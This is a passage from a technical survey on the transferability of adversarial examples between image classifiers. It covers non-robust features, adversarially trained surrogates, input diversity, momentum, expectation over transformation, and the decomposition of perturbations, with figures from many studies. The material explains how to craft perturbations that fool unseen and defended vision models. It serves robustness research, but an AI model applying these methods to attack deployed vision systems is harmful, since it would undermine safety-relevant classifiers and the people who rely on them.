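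A control experiment used perturbations computed from an adversarially trained network, which is rarely fooled by changes this small. A network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible content.

When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random instead, accuracy on clean images rose to 63.3%. This is weaker evidence than the next-class result, because a perturbation towards "cat" can also slightly strengthen visible features of cats. In the next-class version, the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

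*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) interprets the experiment as one model learning from another's errors. In Wallace's own experiment, a network trained on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong still did well on the original test set. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) replies that both experiments show the same phenomenon. If a model labels a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, a new model trained on that mistake can learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. Under both interpretations, the second network learns features from the first that also work on clean images.

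### The transfer test with five architectures

If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, an architecture that learns a lot from the ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on clean test images. They also trained the same architectures normally and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled them. Architectures that reached higher accuracy after training on the next-class images were fooled more often when trained normally. The trend also held when an attack counted as successful only if the target model predicted the attacker's intended class.

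Five points from a single surrogate are weak evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues plot the relation without giving a correlation coefficient. All five architectures had the same training images but learned the ResNet-50's features to different degrees, so architecture must also affect which features a network learns.

Nakkiran tested the link by making adversarial examples that don't transfer. The method optimizes a perturbation to fool one ResNet-18 while leaving ten others unaffected. The resulting examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained ResNet-18 only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. The non-transferring examples were also useless as training data, since a network trained on next-class images made this way scored 2.5% on clean test images, compared with 23.7% for PGD images. Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs",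 meaning quirks of one trained network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist and noted that this result fits the trend from the five architectures.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often ordinary attacks produce bugs. They attacked one network and checked how much the perturbation changed the average output of four copies trained from different random starting weights. They counted an example as a bug if that output barely changed. On CIFAR-10, many small perturbations were bugs, while most larger ones changed features that the copies shared. However, the copies all had the same architecture as the attacked network, so this measure can't distinguish features that any network would learn from features that only a ResNet would learn.

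Bugs are also easy to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images, ordinary ones kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with only 3.9% for those built by Nakkiran's method. An attacker who transforms the image at every step would therefore tend to avoid bugs.

### The same network trained without labels

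*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal features to two altered copies of one photograph. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. Li and colleagues then added a linear classifier to each network, fitted it with labels, and attacked every network through the same classification loss.

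Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between a supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. They transferred poorly between models trained with different methods, even between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50, which is the cleanest comparison because the architecture is the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the training method affects transfer much more than architecture does. But their three supervised architectures are all convolutional, so the result doesn't show how well adversarial examples transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

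Non-robust features were also much less useful to the other learning methods. Li and colleagues built images that carried only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised network, and trained new networks on each set. With contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust images reached 79% of the accuracy achieved with natural images, while those trained on the non-robust images reached 43%. The lowest figure for non-robust images among the four methods was 31%. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

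This rules out the strongest form of the claim, that the data alone determine which fragile features a network uses. It is weaker evidence against the definition, which measures a feature's usefulness by its correlation with labels, because contrastive training never uses labels and so is less likely to find those features. Four years earlier, Engstrom and colleagues had written that they did not mean adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset, and that some of the features behind them might be learnable only by certain architectures.

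Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the new images gave a network that kept 48.2% accuracy under attacks of length 0.25, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training on the original images. So changing only the images can make a network more robust, but the effect is much smaller under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8 per pixel value, the network kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

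Most object detectors learn from labelled boxes, and many start from a backbone trained to classify the same public photographs (a later section covers the measured effects of this shared pretraining). The results from Li and colleagues are therefore no reason to expect detectors to differ as much as supervised and contrastive networks do. Li and colleagues also found that, on a single network, an attack on the contrastive loss had little effect on the classification loss, and vice versa. This finding may be more relevant, because detectors with different heads also have different losses and may behave the same way.

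### Adversarially trained surrogates

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so adversarially trained networks should make poor surrogates if transfer depends only on those features. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, changing each pixel value by up to 2. They then used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attacks changed each pixel value in 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16. Lower accuracy in the table means stronger transfer.

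| Surrogate | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target. Comparisons between the two columns are less reliable because the adversarially trained models were already less accurate on clean images, with accuracy mostly between 56% and 69%.

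Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. They show that an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responds to feather texture and background. If so, the shared features that let these attacks transfer are robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between ordinary models within some architecture families, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, which is similar to the pattern among detectors.

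Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a different result for undefended targets. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, and the attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On ImageNet, undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 25 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the worst defended surrogate was more effective than the undefended ones, but only by 1.7 points.

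The size of the perturbations may explain the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 4 on ImageNet, a quarter of the limit that Awad and colleagues used. Robust features are by definition hard to change, so an attack that works through them needs a larger perturbation. Crawford and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks changed mostly shared features only when the limit reached about 32. The strength of the surrogate's adversarial training probably matters too. Awad and colleagues trained their models against small perturbations, and Jiang and Chen found that light adversarial training helps a surrogate most. Djilani and colleagues say their results differ from earlier work partly because their surrogates were extremely robust, while the earlier ones were only mildly robust.

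### Weaknesses shared by defended models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that large perturbations can exaggerate transfer because they damage any model's accuracy. In their main tests, they therefore changed each pixel value by at most 4 and used only images that every model had classified correctly. PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and examples from the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Six other attacks also transferred poorly in both directions, so, as in the contrastive experiment, a shared architecture was not enough for attacks to transfer well.

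Adversarial examples transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures 5.8% of the time on average. This is low, but the models were hard to fool even with direct attacks. For example, images crafted on a Swin-B fooled a ViT-B 13.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for a direct attack. Examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary architectures only 2.8% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each model is sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps had almost nothing in common between ordinary classifiers but agreed to some extent between adversarially trained ones.

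A second family of defences tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, by blurring, compression or a diffusion model. Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations through one fast diffusion-based purifier and tested them on eight other purifiers. The success rates ranged from 58.0% to 96.2%, and averaged 80.4% with the undefended classifier included. Every test used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier, so the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. That knowledge doesn't guarantee success, because perturbations optimised through a simple averaging filter fooled the same classifier behind DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4% of the time.

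### Unequal transfer in the two directions

Shared features alone can't make transfer between two models stronger in one direction, because the models share the same features whichever one is the surrogate. Transfer can be unequal if one model also relies on more features that the other doesn't use. Suppose that model A uses two fragile features, and model B uses the same two plus eight more, all with equal weight and each tied to its own pixel value. If the perturbation has a maximum length of 1, an attack on A changes only the two shared features and raises B's loss by 1.41. An attack on B spreads the same length over ten features and raises A's loss by only 0.63.

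Wang and colleagues explain their results similarly. Adversarially trained models are sensitive to compact regions of the image that ordinary models also use, while ordinary models are sensitive to many other places that adversarially trained ones ignore. But this doesn't fully account for the gap between the two directions of transfer. Their attacks limited the change to each pixel value, not the total length of the change. Under that limit, both attacks in the example change the two shared features by the full amount, and the losses rise equally. The robust target's lower sensitivity explains part of the gap. As a share of what a direct attack achieves, transfer was 1.2% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one and 5.6% in reverse, a smaller gap than in the raw rates.

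Attacks also transfer unequally between ordinary models of different designs. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, to the convolutional Inception-v3 succeeded much more often than the reverse, for every method tested. Similarly, in *AdvSerial*, patches transferred better from a DETR variant to YOLO detectors than from YOLO detectors to the DETR variant. Both results would fit the feature explanation if transformers relied mainly on features that convolutional networks also use, while convolutional networks relied on many others as well.

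Researchers could test whether differences in features cause the unequal transfer by running the mislabelling experiment in both directions, training each model on perturbations made with the other. If so, the model that is easier to fool should also learn more from the other's perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues made perturbations only with a ResNet-50 when they compared architectures, so their results can't settle the question.

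## Input diversity: poor transfer as overfitting to one model

Shared gradients and shared features explain why a perturbation can transfer at all. They don't explain why two attacks on the same surrogate, with the same limit on pixel changes, can differ fourfold in how often they fool the same target. A further explanation is that an attack can fit its surrogate too closely, and so rely on the quirks that Nakkiran calls "bugs" instead of patterns that other networks share. Nothing in the surrogate's loss tells the two apart. (The bias-based account in the next section treats quirks due to random initialisation as a separate component.)

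### An attack as a kind of training

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares making an adversarial example to training a model. Training adjusts a network's weights to fit one set of images, and testing on other images shows whether the fit carries over. An attack adjusts pixel values to fit one network, the surrogate, which therefore corresponds to the training set. The target network corresponds to the test set, so white-box success is like training accuracy and transfer is like test accuracy.

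Xie and colleagues reasoned from the same comparison that an attacker might randomly transform the image under attack, just as people who train image classifiers randomly crop, resize or rotate training photographs to limit overfitting. Researchers had also already used random resizing as a defence, because many adversarial examples stop working once their size changes. Resizing the image during the attack therefore gives the optimisation harder cases to work on.

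Under the overfitting explanation, the one-step attack FGSM underfits the surrogate because it relies on a single gradient, while the iterative attack I-FGSM climbs greedily to a nearby peak in the surrogate's loss, which other networks may not have. Xie and colleagues tested both on ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and changes of up to 15 per pixel value. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 64.6% of the images and the unseen Inception-v4 on 23.5%. I-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 99.9% but Inception-v4 on only 14.8%. This matches the pattern of overfitting, with the surrogate as the training set and the unseen network as the test set. The same reversal appeared in all 12 ordered pairs of ordinarily trained networks.

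### Resizing and padding at random

The method that Xie and colleagues proposed is called DI²-FGSM, for "diverse inputs iterative FGSM". It changes one thing in the I-FGSM update, which is the image at which the attacker computes the gradient:

$$x^{adv}_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{adv}_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,\, T(x^{adv}_n; p),\, y)\big)\Big\}$$

T transforms the image with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. To transform a 299 × 299 image, T resizes it to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels square, then places it at a random position on a blank 330 × 330 canvas. An image resized to 310 pixels leaves 20 spare pixels in both height and width, so it can sit in 21 × 21 = 441 positions. Across all sizes, one image has more than 11,000 possible versions. The gradient passes back through the padding and resizing to the original pixels,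 and the step changes the untransformed image, so the finished adversarial example has its normal size and no border. Rotation and flipping also worked, but resizing with padding gave the best transfer.

When p is 0, the attack is the same as I-FGSM, and when p is 1, it never uses the original image. Xie and colleagues varied p while attacking several networks at once. As p rose, success on unseen networks rose and success on the attacked ones fell. Even a small p greatly improved transfer while only slightly reducing success on the attacked networks. They used 0.5 in their main tests and suggested 1 for a target unlike any known network.

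Momentum, the remedy that Dong and colleagues had proposed, leaves the image alone and changes how the attack uses its gradients:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{adv}_n, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x^{adv}_n, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{adv}_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^{adv}_n + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1})\big\}$$

The vector g is a running total of past gradients, and μ sets how quickly old ones fade. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) keeps a single steep gradient from dominating the total. Transfer was best with μ near 1, the value at which old gradients don't fade at all. Suppose one pixel value has normalised gradients of 3, 2, −1 and 2 (in some small unit) over four steps of size 4. Without momentum it moves up, up, down and up, and ends 8 above its start. With momentum and μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and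 6, so it moves up every time and ends 16 above. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes the purpose of momentum as preventing such oscillation.

The attacker combines the two methods by computing the gradient in the momentum formula at the transformed image. The table gives success rates for examples made on Inception-v3. The adversarially trained target is an Inception-v3 that was also trained on adversarial examples made on other networks.

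| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 8.9% |
| Both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 14.3% |

Input diversity more than doubled the transfer of I-FGSM to Inception-v4 without lowering its success rate on the surrogate. It also works outside the FGSM family. Adding it to Carlini and Wagner's attack raised success on Inception-v4 from 5.7% to 16.8%.

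### Too much fitting, or too little

If iterative attacks overfit, running them for more steps should make transfer worse. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen networks gradually fell, while adding momentum kept it high. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet classifiers, also found that fewer steps usually transferred better.

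However, Dong and colleagues set the step size by dividing the permitted change ε by the number of steps, so more steps also meant smaller ones. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) varied step size and number of steps separately on a ResNet-50. With the step size fixed, more steps improved transfer until it levelled off, and I-FGSM eventually overtook FGSM. They conclude that the usual attack stops too early.

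Part of the explanation is the size of the perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, while I-FGSM reverses some of a pixel's movement when its gradient changes sign, as in the example above. I-FGSM's perturbations are therefore shorter at first, though a longer run narrows the gap. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between transfer and the perturbation's L2 length, and Dong and colleagues had suggested that momentum might help partly by making perturbations longer. But length can't fully explain transfer, because I-FGSM eventually transfers better than FGSM even though FGSM's perturbations are already as long as the limit allows.

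Zhang and colleagues also recorded how far the correct class fell in each network's ranking of the 1,000 classes. Attacks that pushed it further down on the surrogate also pushed it further down on the target, so white-box strength and transfer increased together instead of trading off.

Results are mixed on whether more steps help momentum attacks transfer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found that these attacks transfer best within the first 10 steps and can then get worse, which they call overfitting. When Djilani and colleagues used five times as many steps, the success rate of a momentum attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 88.8% to 93.8%, and the success rate of input diversity rose from 94.6% to 99.2%.

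So the comparison of FGSM with I-FGSM shows that white-box success is a poor guide to transfer, but it doesn't show that optimising for longer is what harms transfer. The table above is more direct evidence that white-box success is a poor guide, since four attacks with 99.9% success on the surrogate ranged from 14.8% to 63.9% on Inception-v4.

### What variety adds

Adding momentum to I-FGSM improved transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as much as adding input diversity did, even though momentum doesn't transform the input. So a lack of varied input can't be the only reason I-FGSM transfers badly. Overfitting can still explain this result, because a better optimiser can also help a trained model generalise. But then the explanation covers nearly any change that improves transfer, and it predicts little about which changes will improve it.

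The two methods seem to correct different faults. Input diversity added 20.7 percentage points to I-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v4, and momentum added 21.8. Together they reached 63.9%, more than the 57.3% expected if the gains simply added up. Which method is better alone depends on the surrogate model and how much computation each attack gets. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, input diversity did slightly better on all three ordinary targets. Zhao and colleagues gave input diversity 50 steps and five random copies of the image per step, but gave momentum only 10 steps. In that comparison, input diversity did better on every undefended target (for example, 99.0% against 85.7% on DenseNet-121).

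Xie and colleagues hypothesized that variety helps because networks trained on the same data, such as ImageNet, may have decision boundaries with a similar structure. A perturbation that still works after small transformations lies within a wider region of error, so it is more likely to lie within the target model's region of error too. They left testing this idea to future work.

A network and the random resizing in front of it can also be treated as one function. Each random resize then gives a slightly different surrogate, with the same weights but with the object at a different size and position on the feature grid. Attacking many of these surrogates should average out quirks that depend on exact pixel positions, but not those that come from the weights or architecture.

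Zhao and colleagues tried to measure diversity directly, by how much each transformation changed the network's score for its top class. The change was 0.23 for resizing with padding, 0.0017 for shifting the image, 0.00039 for scaling its pixel values, 0.000091 for adding noise, and −0.035 for mixing in part of another picture. They argue that these differences explain why resizing transferred well and mixing transferred poorly. The middle of the ranking fits less well, since adding noise transferred better than scaling to all four undefended targets.

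*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that combining transformations usually strengthens an attack, but that scaling and mixing stopped helping once the attack also dropped random patches of the perturbation. The images may no longer have resembled anything the network had learned from. Data augmentation in training has the same limit, because a transformation only helps if the object stays recognisable.

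*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation unrelated to overfitting. Many attacks blur the gradient before each step, which loses detail. Resized inputs produce gradients with horizontal and vertical stripes that survive blurring. This may explain why resizing and blurring work well together, but it doesn't explain the results in the table above, where no attack blurred its gradients.

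### Targets that variety does not reach

Input diversity did little against adversarially trained networks. Xie and colleagues tested three of them with adversarial examples made on Inception-v3. Adding input diversity to I-FGSM raised its success rates from 1.5–3.3% to 2.8–5.5%, which were still lower than those of plain FGSM.

Later results are even less favourable. Zhao and colleagues report a 22.9% success rate for input diversity against one adversarially trained network, but this network misclassified 22.2% of the same images without an attack, so the attack added only 0.7 percentage points. Djilani and colleagues limited changes to 4 per pixel value and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's prediction. Attacks generated with input diversity on an ordinary WideResNet-50 succeeded on 1.4% to 2.2% of images against adversarially trained ResNets, and on less than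 1% against the most robust ConvNeXt and Swin models.

In the training analogy, adversarially trained networks are a test set of a different kind from the training set. Resizing a photograph gives the attack no information about how adversarial training changes a network. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues supports this reading, because input diversity became useful against these networks once some of the surrogates were also adversarially trained. They attacked six networks at once, two of them adversarially trained, and tested the examples on a third. With each of the three adversarially trained networks held out in turn, I-FGSM succeeded on 9% to 15% of images, momentum on 16% to 26% and input diversity on 30% to 36%.

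Input diversity also helped nearly as much against defences that used other transformations as against one that shared the attack's own. Xie and colleagues attacked the three best defences from a 2017 competition, with eight networks as surrogates. The first defence resized and padded its input at random, as the attack did. The second removed noise with a separate network, and the third combined compression, rotation, shifting and zooming. Input diversity raised I-FGSM's success by 64%, 62% and 55% of its original value respectively.

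### Expectation over transformation

Random transformations also appear in an older technique with another aim. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) because ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the camera angle or viewpoint changes. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t that the image is likely to undergo, and looks for an altered image x′ that works on average over all of them:

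$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

Here y′ is the class the attacker wants, and d measures how different the altered image looks from the original x when both undergo the same transformation. The patch objective of Wu and colleagues averages over brightness and angle in the same way.

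EOT is a white-box method for making an example survive transformations on a known network, so T should match what will really happen to the image. Input diversity resizes the image and places it on a slightly larger blank canvas only to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate, and the target isn't expected to see images altered this way. Xie and colleagues also point out that EOT averages over transformations at each step, while their attack uses one random draw.

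In practice the difference in computation has narrowed. Zhao and colleagues use several random copies per step, and adversarial examples transferred better with more copies for every transformation they tested. Momentum has a similar effect even with one copy per step, because it keeps a running total of gradients from many random draws. This may be why combining momentum with input diversity improves transfer by more than the sum of their separate gains.

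### Transformer targets and newer transformations

The original test used only convolutional networks, so it didn't measure whether varied inputs help an example transfer to a different kind of architecture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings, including 19 that transform the input. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, and each attack could change pixel values by up to 16. The table shows a selection of the results. The first results column is an average over three convolutional targets, and the second is an average over four vision transformers. Every attack below the second row includes momentum.

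| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Input diversity | 64.8% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| DEM (resizing at several scales at once) | 91.1% | 65.3% | 45.5% |
| DeCoWA (elastic warping) | 96.9% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| OPS (random combinations of transformations) | 98.7% | 94.8% | 60.9% |

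Adding input diversity to momentum raised the success rate by 15 points on the convolutional targets and 18 on the transformers, so the overfitting it reduces is not specific to convolutional networks. But it hardly changed the gap between the two groups, which was 27 points with momentum alone and 24 with input diversity. The gap was still about 26 points with DEM and DeCoWA, although both had far higher success rates. Only OPS nearly closed it, to 4 points, partly because its success rate on convolutional networks was already close to the maximum. The scores in the last column probably come mostly from images that the network gets wrong without an attack, since even I-FGSM scores almost 40%.

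The 2018 version of input diversity is now a baseline. In the benchmark, 13 of the 18 other input transformations had a higher average success rate. Zou and colleagues extended input diversity into DEM, which resizes over a much wider range and combines several scales. DEM did better than most of the newer methods, and only seven scored higher. Some of the newer methods' lead comes from extra computation, because many of them, including OPS, combine gradients from several transformed copies at each step.

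Zhao and colleagues show how much the number of copies can matter. When attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, a method that adds noise to 20 copies of the image succeeded on 68.6% of images, compared with 65.4% for input diversity with one copy. Input diversity reached 76.5% when it also used 20 copies. It also beat the three other transformations they tested when all used the same number of copies, though their comparison doesn't include DEM, DeCoWA or OPS. But in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, mixing in other pictures scores higher than input diversity.

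Transfer rates also differ less sharply between convolutional networks and transformers than the averages suggest. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), attacks made with input diversity on a ResNet-18 fooled DenseNet-121 on 90.4% of images, but ResNet-101, from the same family as the surrogate, on only 61.7%. They fooled the transformer Swin-T on 56.9% and ViT-B, also a transformer, on 30.4%. The success rate on Swin-T was therefore much closer to the rate on ResNet-101 than to the rate on ViT-B.

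*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) suggests why transforming inputs helps attacks transfer across architectures. Given transformed copies of a photograph, the early layers of a convolutional network and a vision transformer often responded to overlapping regions of the object. Some of the changes that a transformation caused in one network also appeared in the other, around the same object parts and edges. The overlap was only partial, which is consistent with the remaining gap in transfer. These models are all classifiers, and a later section covers input diversity on detectors, where the head differs as well.

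## The bias-based account: architecture, data and random initialisation

A perturbation that fits its surrogate too closely relies on quirks of that one network. Some of these quirks come from the random weights that training started from and would disappear if someone retrained the network from different ones, while others come from the network's design and would return in every retrained copy. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (He, Katsman and colleagues, 2018) tries to separate them. It traces adversarial weakness to three sources of bias (architecture, training data and random initialisation) and splits a perturbation into one part for each. Architecture bias here means a systematic tendency in what a network learns that comes from its design.

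The idea extends a conjecture by Wu, Zhu, Tai and E in an earlier manuscript. They proposed that a perturbation has one part specific to the network's initialisation and another that depends on the data, and that the data-dependent part accounts for most of the transfer. According to He and colleagues, the manuscript offered neither theory nor experiments for this, and its reviewers found the idea interesting but unsupported. The same four researchers' next report, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), instead examined properties of the surrogate and the smoothness of its loss. The published version (Wu and Zhu, 2020) also investigates two classes of factors.

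One of their experiments is still relevant to the conjecture. They averaged a ResNet-34's gradient over many copies of a photograph with random noise added, then split the ordinary gradient into a part along this average and a part at right angles to it. A small step in either direction changed the ResNet-34's prediction. A small step along the average also changed a DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step at right angles did not. So part of a gradient can change its own network's prediction without changing another's. However, they averaged over copies of the image, not copies of the network, so the experiment can't show whether random initialisation produced the part that didn't transfer.

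### Splitting a perturbation in two steps

He and colleagues average over networks instead. They train n copies of one architecture on the same data, each from different random weights, and attack the first copy to get an ordinary perturbation Δx. Then they attack the average of the other copies. A quirk of one copy should be missing from most of the others, so the second attack should find mainly what the copies share. The result is the noise-reduced perturbation, where "noise" means the effect of random initialisation:

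$$\Delta x_{nr} \approx A\Big(x,\, y,\, \tfrac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} M_j\Big), \qquad \Delta x_{noise} \approx \Delta x - P_{\Delta x_{nr}}(\Delta x)$$

A is the attack, x the image, y its label and Mⱼ the j-th copy. P_u(v) = (u·v / u·u)u is the projection of v onto u. Subtracting the projection from Δx leaves the part at right angles to the noise-reduced perturbation.

The second step repeats this across architectures:

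$$\Delta x_{data} \approx \mathbb{E}_i\Big[A\Big(x,\, y,\, \tfrac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} M^i_j,\, \Delta x_{nr}\Big)\Big], \qquad \Delta x_{arch} \approx \Delta x_{nr} - P_{\Delta x_{data}}(\Delta x_{nr})$$

Here Mⁱⱼ is the j-th copy of architecture i, and 𝔼 is the average over the architectures. Each attack starts from the noise-reduced perturbation rather than the clean image, so that the resulting perturbation ends up close to the noise-reduced one.

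Take an image with only three pixels and a perturbation Δx = (2, 2, 1). Suppose that attacking the retrained copies gives (2, 2, 0). The projection of Δx onto this vector is 8/8 of (2, 2, 0), or (2, 2, 0), which leaves a noise part of (0, 0, 1). Now suppose that attacking several architectures gives a data perturbation of (3, 0, 0). The projection of (2, 2, 0) onto it is 6/9 of (3, 0, 0), or (2, 0, 0), which leaves an architecture part of (0, 2, 0). Changing the first pixel works on every design, changing the second works on any copy of the surrogate's design, and changing the third works only on the surrogate itself. The three parts add up to Δx if the data part is rescaled from length 3 to length 2, and the derivation by He and colleagues holds only up to such a change of scale.

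### Separating out random initialisation

The experiments used the first 2,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and ten steps of I-FGSM, changing each pixel value by at most about 3.8 on the 0 to 255 scale. He and colleagues attacked one ResNet18, averaged nine retrained copies to get the noise-reduced perturbation, and kept five more copies for testing. The figures are fooling ratios, the share of images on which the perturbation fools a network.

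| Perturbation | Attacked ResNet18 | Nine averaged copies | Five unseen copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| Noise-reduced | 63.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Noise part | 60.2% | 19.8% | 20.3% |

Removing a single direction from the original perturbation lowered its fooling rate by 8 points on the attacked network and 26 points on the unseen copies. Results were similar for DenseNet121, where the noise part fooled the attacked network 64.9% of the time and unseen copies 29.6% of the time. Using more copies improved the separation. When He and colleagues used three ResNet18s instead of ten, the noise part still fooled unseen copies 29.2% of the time.

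He and colleagues also report that the noise part of the ResNet18 perturbation had a length of about 1.319, and the part along the noise-reduced direction about 0.386. The noise part therefore makes up 92% of the perturbation's squared length. The cosine between the original and noise-reduced perturbations is only 0.28, though this is still well above the 0.018 or so expected by chance for images of this size. The noise part thus did little against the copies despite being much longer, and the shorter part accounted for more than half of the transfer.

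The 92% may overstate the share of a perturbation that random initialisation causes. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network has many adversarial directions, but an attack on the averaged copies returns only one. If the original perturbation also uses a second, perpendicular direction that all the copies share, the subtraction leaves it in the noise part. This may be why the noise part still fooled unseen copies a fifth of the time.

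The size of the perturbation also affects transfer. The noise part fooled unseen copies 5.3% of the time when the limit was about 1.3 per pixel value, and 40.0% when it was about 7.7. Crawford and colleagues found a related trend with their test for "bugs", which considers the whole perturbation. By their loosest cut-off, 64.3% of successful examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 were quirks of that network at a limit of 1, 39.6% at a limit of 3, and 0.2% at a limit of 8. The two studies are compatible because most of a perturbation's length can come from one network's quirks while the perturbation still changes the shared features enough to affect other copies.

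### Separating out the architecture

For the second step, He and colleagues used the convolutional networks ResNet18, DenseNet121, GoogLeNet and SENet18, with each serving in turn as the source. They attacked four copies of the source to get the noise-reduced perturbation, then four copies of each of the other three networks to get the data perturbation. They tested the resulting perturbations on newly trained copies of all four networks. The table gives fooling ratios for the architecture part alone.

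| Source | Attacked copies | Unseen copies of the source | Unseen copies of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 52.4% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 54.1% | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 57.9% | 44.8% | 26.2% |
| SENet18 | 47.1% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

The architecture part worked better on its own design in all four cases. The advantage was 17 points for DenseNet121 and 19 for GoogLeNet, but only 7 for ResNet18 and 9 for SENet18. ResNet18 and SENet18 are probably similar, since SENet modules are usually added to a residual network like ResNet18. This method assigns whatever different architectures have in common to the data part, so any bias these two share would end up there.

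The separation from random initialisation is also incomplete. For ResNet18, the architecture part lost 15.5 points when moved from the four copies He and colleagues used to make it to new copies of the same design, and only another 6.6 when moved to other designs. It therefore still depended more on whether the target was one of those four copies than on whether it was a ResNet18 at all. With nine copies instead of four, the 15.5-point loss would probably have been smaller.

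### Recombining the parts

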